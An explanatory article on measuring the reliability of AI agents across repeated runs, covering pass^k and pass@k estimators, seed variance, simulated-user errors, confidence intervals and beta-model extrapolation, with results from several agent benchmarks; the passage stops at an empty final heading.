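# Measuring the reliability of AI agents over repeated runs: pass^k, seed variance, recovery and selective risk

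## What a single run hides

An AI agent's reliability is how consistently it succeeds when it repeats a task. An agent here is a language model that acts through software. It searches files, runs commands, queries a database or clicks through a website, then reads the result and chooses its next action, until it stops. The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even when the task and the model haven't changed. Most published scores come from one attempt at each task, so they contain almost no information about reliability.

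### From runs to a score

Most researchers use vocabulary close to that in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is one item of a benchmark, with a fixed starting state and a rule for judging success. A run, or trial, is one complete attempt at the task. A trajectory is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. The scaffold, which Anthropic also calls a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. Testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, so one model in two scaffolds counts as two agents.

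A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. The grader is often a script that checks the state the agent left behind rather than the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its run with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Developers usually measure an agent's accuracy by running it once on every task, scoring each run 1 or 0, and averaging the scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes this as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards.

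### The per-task success probability

Behind each of those ones and zeros lies a probability. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it for a fixed agent, task and grader. Write x for the task and y for a trajectory, and let r(x, y) equal 1 if the grader accepts the trajectory and 0 if it does not. The per-task success probability is then

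p(x) = E[r(x, y)],

where the average runs over all the trajectories the agent might produce on x. In plainer terms, p is the share of runs in which the agent would solve the task if someone repeated it indefinitely. It is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. Chance decides how a particular run turns out, and it leaves p where it was. Nor does p measure the difficulty of a task in general, since another agent may have a different p on the same task, and so may the same agent under a stricter grader.

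A single run is a very poor way to find p. One pass rules out p = 0 and nothing else; one failure rules out only p = 1. What makes single-run accuracy useful all the same is that the errors partly cancel over many tasks. With T tasks, the expected score is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T,

a quantity known as pass@1. So a one-run benchmark estimates the average of the p's, and tolerably well if T is large. It cannot recover the p's themselves, and very different sets of them have the same average. Milletarì and Kundu give the case of an agent that has p = 0.2 on three quarters of tasks and p = 0.8 on the remaining quarter, for an average of 0.35. An agent with p = 0.35 on every task would have the same expected score, as would one that always solved 35% of the tasks and never solved the others.

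### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.6. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task success probability | 1 on six tasks, 0 on four | 0.6 on all ten |
| Expected single-run accuracy | 60% | 60% |
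| Chance of scoring exactly 6 out of 10 | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that a task it has just passed passes again | 100% | 60% |
| Chance that a task it has just failed passes on a retry | 0% | 60% |
| Chance that a second round matches the first on all ten tasks | 100% | 0.14% |

A user of agent A can find out within a week which six jobs it does, hand those over and keep the other four, but a user of agent B can't rely on it for any job, because any of them may fail on any day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises accuracy in general because an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random. The paper adds that this difference matters more as people supervise agents less. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone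 who reviews its work but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

Agent B does have one advantage when the user can easily check the result, as a programmer can by running tests. Retrying a failed task succeeds six times in ten with B and never with A. A's pattern helps only users whose jobs recur, or are similar enough that past success helps predict the next result.

The last row of the table shows that a second round is almost always enough to distinguish the agents, provided that someone compares the two rounds task by task. Two runs of agent B agree on any one task with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so they agree on all ten only about once in 700 attempts. Comparing totals is not enough, because B's total varies visibly on ten tasks but has a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points on 500. On the larger set, B would score near 60% every time, even though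 it would fail about 40% of the tasks it had solved in the previous round.

Real agents fall between these extremes, and the same agent can behave like A on some tasks and like B on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) start by observing that an agent operating a desktop may succeed at a task once and then fail when repeating it. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software with partial credit for each completed check, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. If only one run of each had been kept, either model could have looked far better than the other.

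### A repeat study on professional tasks

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' results vary across repeated runs of the same task. The study used 108 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a current benchmark of long professional assignments in 11 fields, in which scripts grade the agent's output against an expert's reference. Each agent first ran once on each task, and that score served as the recorded result, as it would on a leaderboard. The researchers then ran the agent five more times on each task under identical settings and sorted every score into a pass, partial or fail band. They labelled a task "varied" if its repeats fell into more than one band.

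The analysis excluded runs that broke down for reasons outside the agent, such as exhausted credit or a dead sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent works). It also counted runs with no tool calls as such breakdowns. Some of those may have been the agent's own failures, so any error from this rule favours the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed all five repeats on 87 of the tasks. It passed 19.3% of the individual repeats, but it passed all five repeats on only 12 tasks (13.8%). It passed another 12 tasks at least once but not every time. The 87 tasks make 435 repeats, of which 19.3% is 84 passes. The 12 tasks it passed every time account for 60 of those, so it passed 24 of the 60 repeats of the other 12 tasks, or 40%.

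Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 of the 87 tasks in all five runs, which makes it much more like agent A than agent B. An agent of A's type with 19.3% accuracy would have passed about 17 tasks every time. An agent of B's type, with p = 0.193 on every task, would almost certainly have passed none of them five times in a row, since 0.193⁵ is below 0.0003. Sonnet 4.6 never passed 63 tasks and seemed to have mastered 12. Its unreliability was mostly confined to the other 12, which it passed in some runs but not others, and these made up half of the 24 tasks it passed at least once. The count of mastered tasks is probably a little high, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row 59% of the time.

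The individual histories show both types. Sonnet 4.6 passed a task about pricing American options in its recorded run and in all five repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model in the same study, scored 1.0 on a task about annotating genetic variants in its recorded run, then 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the repeats, which is agent B's rate. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 1.0 on one task in its recorded run, then 0 on all five repeats. The study counts that last task as stable because its rule compares the repeats with one another, not with the recorded run.

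Recorded successes tended to look worse when the researchers repeated them. Among Sonnet's 87 tasks, 5 of the 15 recorded passes varied, and the score on those 5 fell by 0.31 on average. Of the 36 recorded failures, 8 varied, and the score on those rose by 0.48. Selecting the recorded passes selects lucky runs along with deserved ones, and the luck does not carry over to the repeats, so the drop is not a sign that the agent deteriorated. Suppose that agent B makes one recorded run and several repeats, with no change to the agent. On the tasks it passed in the recorded run, its score drops from 1 to an average of 0.6, and on the tasks it failed, its score rises from 0 to 0.6. Weighted by how often each happens, the average change is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

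Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Sediqin and colleagues found the cancellation it predicts, with a mean change over all tasks of +0.03 or less for every model. Their figures for the separate bands somewhat exaggerate the effect because they cover only the tasks that varied. A varied task with a recorded pass must have at least one repeat below a pass, so its average is almost certain to fall.

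The size of the instability is less certain than its existence. In a second campaign, the researchers repeated 50 of the 87 tasks, drawn at random within groups, under all five of their agent configurations. Sonnet 4.6's results varied between runs on 23 of the 50 tasks (46.0%), when the 25.3% rate in the larger set would predict about 13. The researchers conclude that a verdict from five runs is itself a sample.

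Both sets of results contain 15 recorded passes, of which 5 varied, and 9 partial scores that varied, with identical average changes in each case. Independent campaigns would be very unlikely to match this closely. It seems more likely that the 50 tasks included nearly all the unstable ones, in which case the lower figure is a better guide to the whole benchmark.

The other four configurations varied on 18% to 28% of the same 50 tasks, and three newer ones, added later, varied on 28% to 40%. Results also varied on Terminal-Bench, whose 66 command-line tasks are graded only pass or fail. Sediqin and colleagues used five public leaderboard runs per task for each of five configurations. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same configuration failed at least once in its five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 recorded passes. These runs were less controlled than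 those on Agents' Last Exam because they came from outside submissions with their own scaffolds and settings, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so many failures.

### What "seed" means

Researchers often describe repeated runs as runs with different "seeds" and call the variation between them seed variance. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random draws, so an experimenter who sets it can replay a run. Research on agents uses the word more loosely. Rabanser and colleagues write that they ran each task five times "with different random seeds", but they also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, so the seed should have no effect. They attribute the remaining variation to other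 sources, such as rounding in the hardware.

Many hosted models offer no dependable seed. OpenAI marks the seed parameter as deprecated in its API reference for *Create chat completion* and promises only a best effort at repeatable output. A user in the forum thread *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API* reported that this newer OpenAI interface did not support the parameter. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that requests return an error if they change the temperature or the two other random sampling settings from their defaults. Seed variance is therefore best understood as the variation between runs set up identically, whether or not a seed could be set.

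### Separate questions about reliability

Repeating the runs settles only part of what a user might want to know. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a division from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and treat consistency, robustness and predictability as separate properties, none of which follows from high accuracy. (They add safety, meaning how much harm the failures do.)

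A single run doesn't show whether success repeats. Agents A and B differ in this, and pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, measures it directly. A single run also doesn't show whether the agent works the same way each time. Agent A could solve its six tasks by a different sequence of actions in every run, which would trouble an auditor who has to approve the procedure but not someone who wants only the result. Recovery may also go untested, because a perfect record when nothing goes wrong is no evidence about what happens when a tool times out halfway through a job. Finally, a single run doesn't show whether the agent can predict its own failures. If agent B could tell in advance which of its runs would fail, and handed those back, its user could trust the rest. Agent A, though consistent, might report success as confidently on the four tasks it never solves as on the six it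 does.

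## How pass^k and pass@k are computed

Pass@k and pass^k both describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds. Pass^k, read aloud as "pass hat k", is the probability that every run succeeds. For one task with success probability p, and runs that don't influence one another, the formulas are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

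A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. At k = 1, both metrics equal expected single-run accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent ever solves, while pass^k falls towards the share it never fails.

### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and supplied the estimator that researchers now use. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem had unit tests, which run the finished function on known inputs and compare the outputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% when it made 100 attempts per problem and only one had to pass. A programmer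 who has the tests can achieve the second result in practice, because the tests pick out the good attempt and the others use only computing time.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as airline customer service, where each customer gets one conversation and can't choose the best of 100, so the company needs the agent to succeed every time. They built the benchmark at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents.

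### How τ-bench tests an agent

In τ-bench, an agent serves a customer of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent must follow a written policy and has tools that read or change a database of users, orders and flights. A second language model plays the customer, using hidden instructions that describe who the customer is and what they want. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

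In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each would save. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the final database records the return of the bottle and no other change, and if its messages include 54.04 and 41.64.

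The grading works only if each task has a single correct final state, so Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no successes for ambiguity. They also admit that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

When an experimenter repeats a task, the wording of the conversation changes, but the database, the policy and the customer's instructions stay the same. Yao and colleagues deliberately put most of the randomness in the simulated customer by setting its temperature to 1 and the agent's to 0.

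### Estimating both measures from a set of runs

What an experimenter has for each task is a number of runs, n, and a count of successes, c.

Any particular group of k runs has probability pᵏ of being all successes. The experimenter could look at the first k runs alone, write down 1 if they all succeeded and 0 otherwise, and be right on average. That would waste the remaining runs. Taking every possible group of k runs and averaging the ones and zeros has the same expected value and wastes nothing. There are C(n,k) such groups, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^k for the task is therefore

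C(c,k) / C(n,k).

Pass@k follows from the groups that contain only failures, of which there are C(n−c,k). Every other group has at least one success, so the estimate is

1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repeats of the whole experiment, their estimates would average out to the true values. The last step is to average each estimator's results over the tasks.

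Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 3. The runs form 56 possible groups of three, and 20 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56 ≈ 0.357. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because with only two failures every group of three includes a success. An estimate of 1 is crude for a task that the agent has failed twice, but both estimates become useful when averaged over many tasks.

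### Why the shortcut formula is too high

In the example, the unbiased estimate is the chance of drawing three successes without putting any back, which is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.357. The plug-in estimate, which estimates p by c/n and raises that to the power k, gives (6/8)³ = 0.422. It is higher because it allows the same successful run to count more than once.

The error doesn't cancel over many tasks, because the curve xᵏ is convex (it bends upwards). The plug-in estimate rises more when c/n is above p than it falls when c/n is below p by the same amount. For a task with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true pass^2 is 0.25. The plug-in estimate is 1 if both runs succeed (probability 0.25), 0.25 if one succeeds (probability 0.5) and 0 if neither does, so it averages 0.375. The bias can also be large with more runs. An agent with p = 0.9 has a true pass^8 of 0.43, but plug-in estimates from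 eight runs average 0.58. For pass@k, the curve bends the other way, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

Published figures contain this bias. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, and ran each model 20 times per task. Its table lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a pass^20 of 15.53% and names the plug-in formula as the method. When n and k are both 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time, which for Opus 4.6 was 70 tasks, or 13.8%. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%, which is exactly the share of tasks it always passed (241 of 507). Opus 5 passed another 160 tasks at least once, and the plug-in formula would have added a positive amount for each, so the table seems to mix the two methods.

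Neither formula works when k is larger than n. Eight runs, for example, contain no group of twenty. No other formula based on c can give an unbiased estimate either, because its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, which cannot equal p²⁰ for every p when n is 8. Estimating pass^k or pass@k for k larger than n requires an assumption about how p varies between tasks.

### The average must come last

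Raising an agent's published accuracy to the power k is a common but mistaken way to compute pass^k, because it is correct only when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Agent B from the previous section has a 0.6 chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Agent A also has 60% accuracy, but it always solves the same six tasks in ten, so its pass^8 is 60%.

**Pass^k is calculated by raising each task's success rate to the power k and then averaging the results; averaging first gives a smaller number whenever the success rates differ.** This is again due to convexity, but here the shortcut underestimates pass^k, whereas the plug-in formula for a single task overestimates it. An average accuracy of m therefore only tells us that pass^k is between mᵏ, as with B, and m, as with A. With m = 0.6 and k = 8, that range is 0.017 to 0.60, which is too wide to be useful.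 The range is narrow only for an agent that almost never fails. For example, an average accuracy of 99.4% guarantees a pass^3 of at least 98%.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each of its financial auditing tasks. The table below gives the results, with the mistaken calculation in the third column.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@1 to the 8th power | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
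| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The shortcut would put Opus 5.5's pass^8 at 5%, but the model passed 44% of the tasks in all eight runs. Sol and Astra have the same accuracy, but Sol passes more tasks on every run and Astra passes more at least once. Sol is the better choice for someone who can't check the audits, and Astra is better for someone who can check them easily. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has an accuracy of only 0.29, but its pass^8 of 0.16 makes it more reliable than both Astra and Terra.

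*SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from accuracy. This ratio is the chance that, after one success on a task, the next k − 1 runs of that task also succeed. For k = 8 on the auditing tasks, it is 64% for Opus 5.5, 55% for GLM-5.2 and 30% for Astra. The ratio doesn't measure how much an agent can do, so it makes sense only alongside accuracy.

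### Results on τ-bench and its successors

The best agent in the original study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and passed 61.2% of retail runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%, and Yao and colleagues concluded that such agents were too inconsistent for real deployment. Its pass^8 was still more than ten times the 2% that an agent like B would have had with the same retail pass rate. GPT-4o seems to have had a core of tasks, perhaps a quarter of them, that it could do almost every time.

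Accuracy on the original tasks then rose quickly. Within about a year, Sierra reported that the best models passed more than 80% of retail runs. A second version, τ²-bench, added telephone support, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must talk the customer through using them. In *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on training agents, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.90 on τ²-bench with a pass^3 of 0.82. A much smaller model trained with the paper's method averaged 0.89, but its pass^3 was 0.78.

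Sierra released a third version in March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it corrected many of the older tasks, added voice calls, and introduced a banking domain that still checks the final database. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking tasks. The agent must find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents, and it can use some tools only after finding them mentioned there. An average task needs about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

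The newest pass^k figures from the benchmark's developers are for this domain. Sierra's May 2026 update, *τ-knowledge*, reports a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% for GPT-5.5. Sierra compares this with 25.5% and 9.3% for the best model at launch, and says pass^4 has more than doubled. That overstates the gain, because Shi and colleagues had already obtained a pass^4 of 13.4% from the same model with a different search method. The 9.3% appears to come from the method with the best single-run score. On the 97 tasks, pass^4 scores of 9.3%, 13.4% and 20.6% correspond to 9, 13 and 20 tasks passed in all four runs, so the improvement over the best earlier result is about half. Unlike the earlier models, the later ones could also choose freely among search methods.

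More recent models have higher accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, but it lists only average scores. An average of 51.3% is compatible with any pass^4 from 7% to 51%.

For the newest models, pass^k figures come mostly from other benchmarks. On *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests long business tasks and also checks whether the agent followed the required process, GPT-6 Sol passed 61.3% of runs and had a pass^3 of 40.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash both passed 43.3% of runs, but had pass^3 scores of 26% and 22%, respectively. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on single runs (0.68 to 0.67) but lower on pass^3 (0.53 to 0.58).

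A model's consistency seems to vary with the task. GPT-6 Astra was the less consistent of two equally accurate models on the auditing tasks. On Thinkingbox, it ranked fifth in accuracy, at 58.3%, but second in pass^20, at 46.9%. Anyone choosing an agent for its reliability would have to measure that reliability on tasks like their own.

### What a pass^k figure means

Pass^8 measures how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at one task, as if eight customers had the same order history and the same request. A pass^8 of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 25% chance of serving the next eight customers correctly. If those customers bring tasks drawn at random, the chance of serving them all is the average accuracy to the eighth power, although the same calculation gives the wrong value for pass^k. That chance is about 2% for GPT-4o in the retail domain and 1.7% for both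 agent A and agent B. A's consistency therefore doesn't help it serve a series of unrelated customers unless the operator sends it only the requests it can handle.

Errors by the simulated user can also lower pass^k. If the model playing the customer forgets its instructions or invents a detail, a faultless agent can fail. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise read 194 banking conversations, and they found errors serious enough to prevent success in 4 of them, or about 2%. The effect compounds over k runs. If such errors were spread evenly over tasks and always caused a failure, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of about 0.85.

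The rate can be much higher. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark to Japanese and used a language model to identify the cause of each failure. Of the 63 failed retail runs by GLM-5.2, the model attributed 36 to the simulated user and 23 to the agent. The researchers suspect that the simulated user follows its guidelines less closely in Japanese. With simulated-user errors in about one conversation in ten, a perfect agent's pass^8 could be as low as 0.41.

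Yao and colleagues argue that real customers are also confused and forgetful, and that a good agent should cope. This is fair when the customer accepts a lamp without checking its features, as happened in one of their runs. It is less convincing when the simulated customer states a goal that contradicts its instructions, because the agent then cannot reach the state the grader checks for.

Scores also depend on how broken runs are counted. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench's software treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the score. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks under that rule and 28.7% when the researchers counted such runs as failures. Pass^k is especially sensitive to this choice. If an agent succeeds in four of eight runs and returns nothing in the other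 four, its estimated pass^3 is 4/56, or about 0.07, when the empty runs count as failures. If they are left out, the agent has four successes in four runs and a pass^3 of 1.

The right k depends on how the agent is used. If a person reviews each result before it takes effect, single-run accuracy covers most of what matters. If an agent prepares a report unattended every weekday, pass^5 is the share of such reports that would be correct on all five days of a week. A larger k is a stricter test, but it requires at least k runs of every task, and errors by the simulated user cause a growing share of the failures. Many benchmarks stop at 3 or 4 runs because of cost, which is too few to distinguish an agent that fails one time in a hundred from one that fails one time in thirty.

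### When pass@k is the better measure

Pass@k suits tasks where a quick, trustworthy check can identify a good attempt and a failed attempt does no damage, such as writing code against a thorough set of tests. An agent that solves a hard problem one time in five is very useful for such tasks, since ten attempts will include a correct solution 89% of the time, and its poor pass^k doesn't matter.

Pass@k is an upper limit because it assumes that the check always identifies a correct attempt if there is one. Chen and colleagues' results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, show how much depends on that check. Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the unit tests were used to choose among them. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it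 solved 44.5%, so most of the gain disappeared.

An imperfect check is least reliable on hard tasks. Suppose the tests accept every correct solution and 5% of bad ones, and the user retries until a solution passes. If the agent is right one time in ten, 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it is right one time in a hundred, only 17% are, because the agent produces many more bad solutions for each correct one, and the tests wrongly accept some of them.

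Tuning an agent for either pass@k or pass^k may make it worse on the other. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a small Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, so at least one is more likely to be correct, but this variation also lowers pass^k.

Pass@k doesn't account for the time and computing power that retries take. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries may be undesirable on long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of both. Pass@k also assumes that every attempt starts from the same state. A benchmark can restore its database after each run, but if an airline's AI agent cancels the wrong ticket, that ticket is still cancelled when the second attempt begins.

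## How precise a pass^k figure is, and how far it can be extended

A pass^k score comes from a few runs on each of perhaps a hundred tasks, so a second experiment with the same agent would give a somewhat different score. The size of this sampling error depends on the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and whether the score is meant to describe only those tasks or others like them. Extending the score to a k larger than the number of runs per task adds uncertainty that more tasks don't remove.

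### The error on one task

The unbiased estimator averages over every possible group of k runs. Those groups overlap, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and they contain less information than the same number of separate groups would. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance from this overlap. Suppose two groups have r runs in common. Together they contain 2k − r different runs, so both succeed with probability p^(2k−r). With no runs in common, the probability would be p^(2k). The difference is the covariance of the two groups, and the variance of the estimate is the average covariance over all pairs of groups:

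variance = Σ w(r) × [p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)], summed from r = 1 to r = k.

Here w(r) = C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k), the chance that two groups picked at random share exactly r runs.

Take n = 4, k = 2 and p = 0.5, so that the true pass^2 is 0.25. The four runs form six pairs. Two pairs picked at random share one run with probability 4/6 and are the same pair with probability 1/6. The variance is therefore

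4/6 × (0.125 − 0.0625) + 1/6 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.073,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.27, more than the value itself. Two separate pairs would have given 0.31, so using all six helps only a little. A pass^2 for a single task from four runs is close to worthless, since it can only come out as 0, 0.17, 0.5 or 1.

### Averaging over tasks

The errors on different tasks partly cancel when averaged. Over 100 tasks like the one above, the standard error of the average is 0.27/√100, or 2.7 percentage points. It is often smaller on real benchmarks, because tasks that the agent almost always or almost never passes add little error.

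An experimenter who doesn't know the p's in advance can plan for the worst case. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion, does this for pass@k and recommends between 2k and 4k runs per task. The advice carries over to pass^k, because exchanging success and failure turns one variance formula into the other. For pass^4, the worst case is a benchmark made up entirely of tasks with p around 0.85:

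| Runs per task | Standard deviation on one task | 95% margin over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | ±9.8 points |
| 8 | 0.33 | ±6.4 points |
| 16 | 0.23 | ±4.4 points |

These margins describe how far the score may be from what unlimited runs on the same tasks would give. Most readers want to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and for that the margin has to allow for the choice of tasks as well. Milletarì and Kundu treat the benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a larger population. With M tasks, the variance of the score is then

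(variance of pᵏ between tasks + average variance from the runs) / M.

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Agent A always passes the same six tasks in ten, so its runs add no error. Its pass^k would still vary between draws of 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, because some draws would contain more of the tasks it can do than others. Counting every run as a separate task understates this variation. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of average accuracy, with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, that mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

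When k equals n, each task counts as either passed in every run or not, and the standard error formula reduces to √(q(1−q)/M), where q is the pass^n score. GPT-5.5 passed 20 of Sierra's 97 banking tasks in all four runs. The standard error of that score is 4.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%. The earlier result of 13 tasks falls just inside it.

That doesn't settle whether the improvement was real, because both results come from the same tasks and a paired comparison is more sensitive. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test for this. It considers only the tasks on which the two results differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If the later set-up passed the same 13 tasks as the earlier one and 7 more, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. If it gained 10 tasks and lost 3, the figure would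 be 9%. The published totals are compatible with either case, so developers should publish results task by task.

### When to bootstrap

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. The experimenter draws M tasks at random from the benchmark's M tasks, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each task together, and then recomputes pass^k. They repeat both steps a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap is a good choice when the score should apply to tasks beyond the benchmark, or when some tasks have more runs than others. It also works for comparing two agents, as long as each draw uses the same tasks for both.

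A post on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, applied a bootstrap of this kind to pass rates on Terminal-Bench and found the top two agents statistically tied.

The bootstrap also avoids a problem with the exact formula, which depends on the unknown p. If the experimenter substitutes the observed success rate, any task that passed every run gets an estimated error of zero, even though an agent with p = 0.8 passes four runs out of four 41% of the time. With only a couple of dozen tasks, both methods are unreliable and tend to give intervals that are too narrow. If the tasks come in families, such as ten variants of one refund request, the bootstrap should resample whole families.

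### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

An experimenter with five runs per task can't compute pass^20 directly, but can estimate it by assuming a shape for the distribution of p over tasks. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β). When both parameters are large, most tasks have a p near that mean, as with agent B. When both are below 1, most tasks have a p near 0 or 1, as with agent A. Under this model,

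pass^k = B(α+k, β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the integral that makes the distribution's probabilities add up to 1. For whole-number k, the ratio is a simple product:

pass^k = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1).

Each factor is the chance that the next run succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise because each success makes it more likely that the task is easy. Accuracy is 60% both with α = 6 and β = 4 and with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, but pass^8 is 5% in the first case and 29% in the second.

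The experimenter picks the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues used this method to forecast pass@k in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem than those of earlier methods. They also recommend spending more attempts on the hardest problems, which determine pass@k when k is large. For pass^k, the tasks the agent almost never fails matter most. Swapping success and failure in their formula for the best allocation puts the most runs on tasks with a success rate p near (2k−1)/2k, or 0.94 for pass^8.

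Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested the method on pass^k itself. They fitted a weighted mixture of up to four beta distributions, so pass^k is the weighted average of each component's value under the formula above, and chose the number of components with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Their data covered 104 combinations of an open-weight model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts at each question. They fitted the model to a few of the attempts, predicted pass^60, and compared the prediction with the unbiased estimate from all 80. The table gives the average error in percentage points, alongside that of the plug-in formula, which raises each task's observed success rate to the power 60.

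| Benchmarks | Plug-in, 5 runs | Beta mixture, 5 runs | Plug-in, 20 runs | Beta mixture, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four maths contests, 30 problems each | 17.0 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Five maths contests, 30 to 53 problems each | 23.4 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions | 14.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The plug-in formula is a weak baseline for estimating pass^60 from five runs. A task that failed once contributes only 0.8⁶⁰, or about one in 650,000, so the result is effectively the share of tasks that passed all five runs, which estimates pass^5. The beta method's error of 2 points from five runs is very good, but its error of 10 points on a small maths contest is too large to rank similar models. Allowing a mixture of beta distributions made little difference, since the selection criterion chose a single distribution in 95% of fits. When k was no larger than the number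 of runs, the unbiased estimator was the most accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it for that case.

They also computed 95% intervals for 20 models on one 30-problem contest, using five runs per problem. The intervals for pass^60 were 30 points wide on average, and all 20 contained the reference value. The intervals account for variation in the choice of problems, but the reference value came from the same 30 problems, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. All the data come from exam-style questions, and no comparable test exists for agents that use tools.

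### A Bayesian alternative

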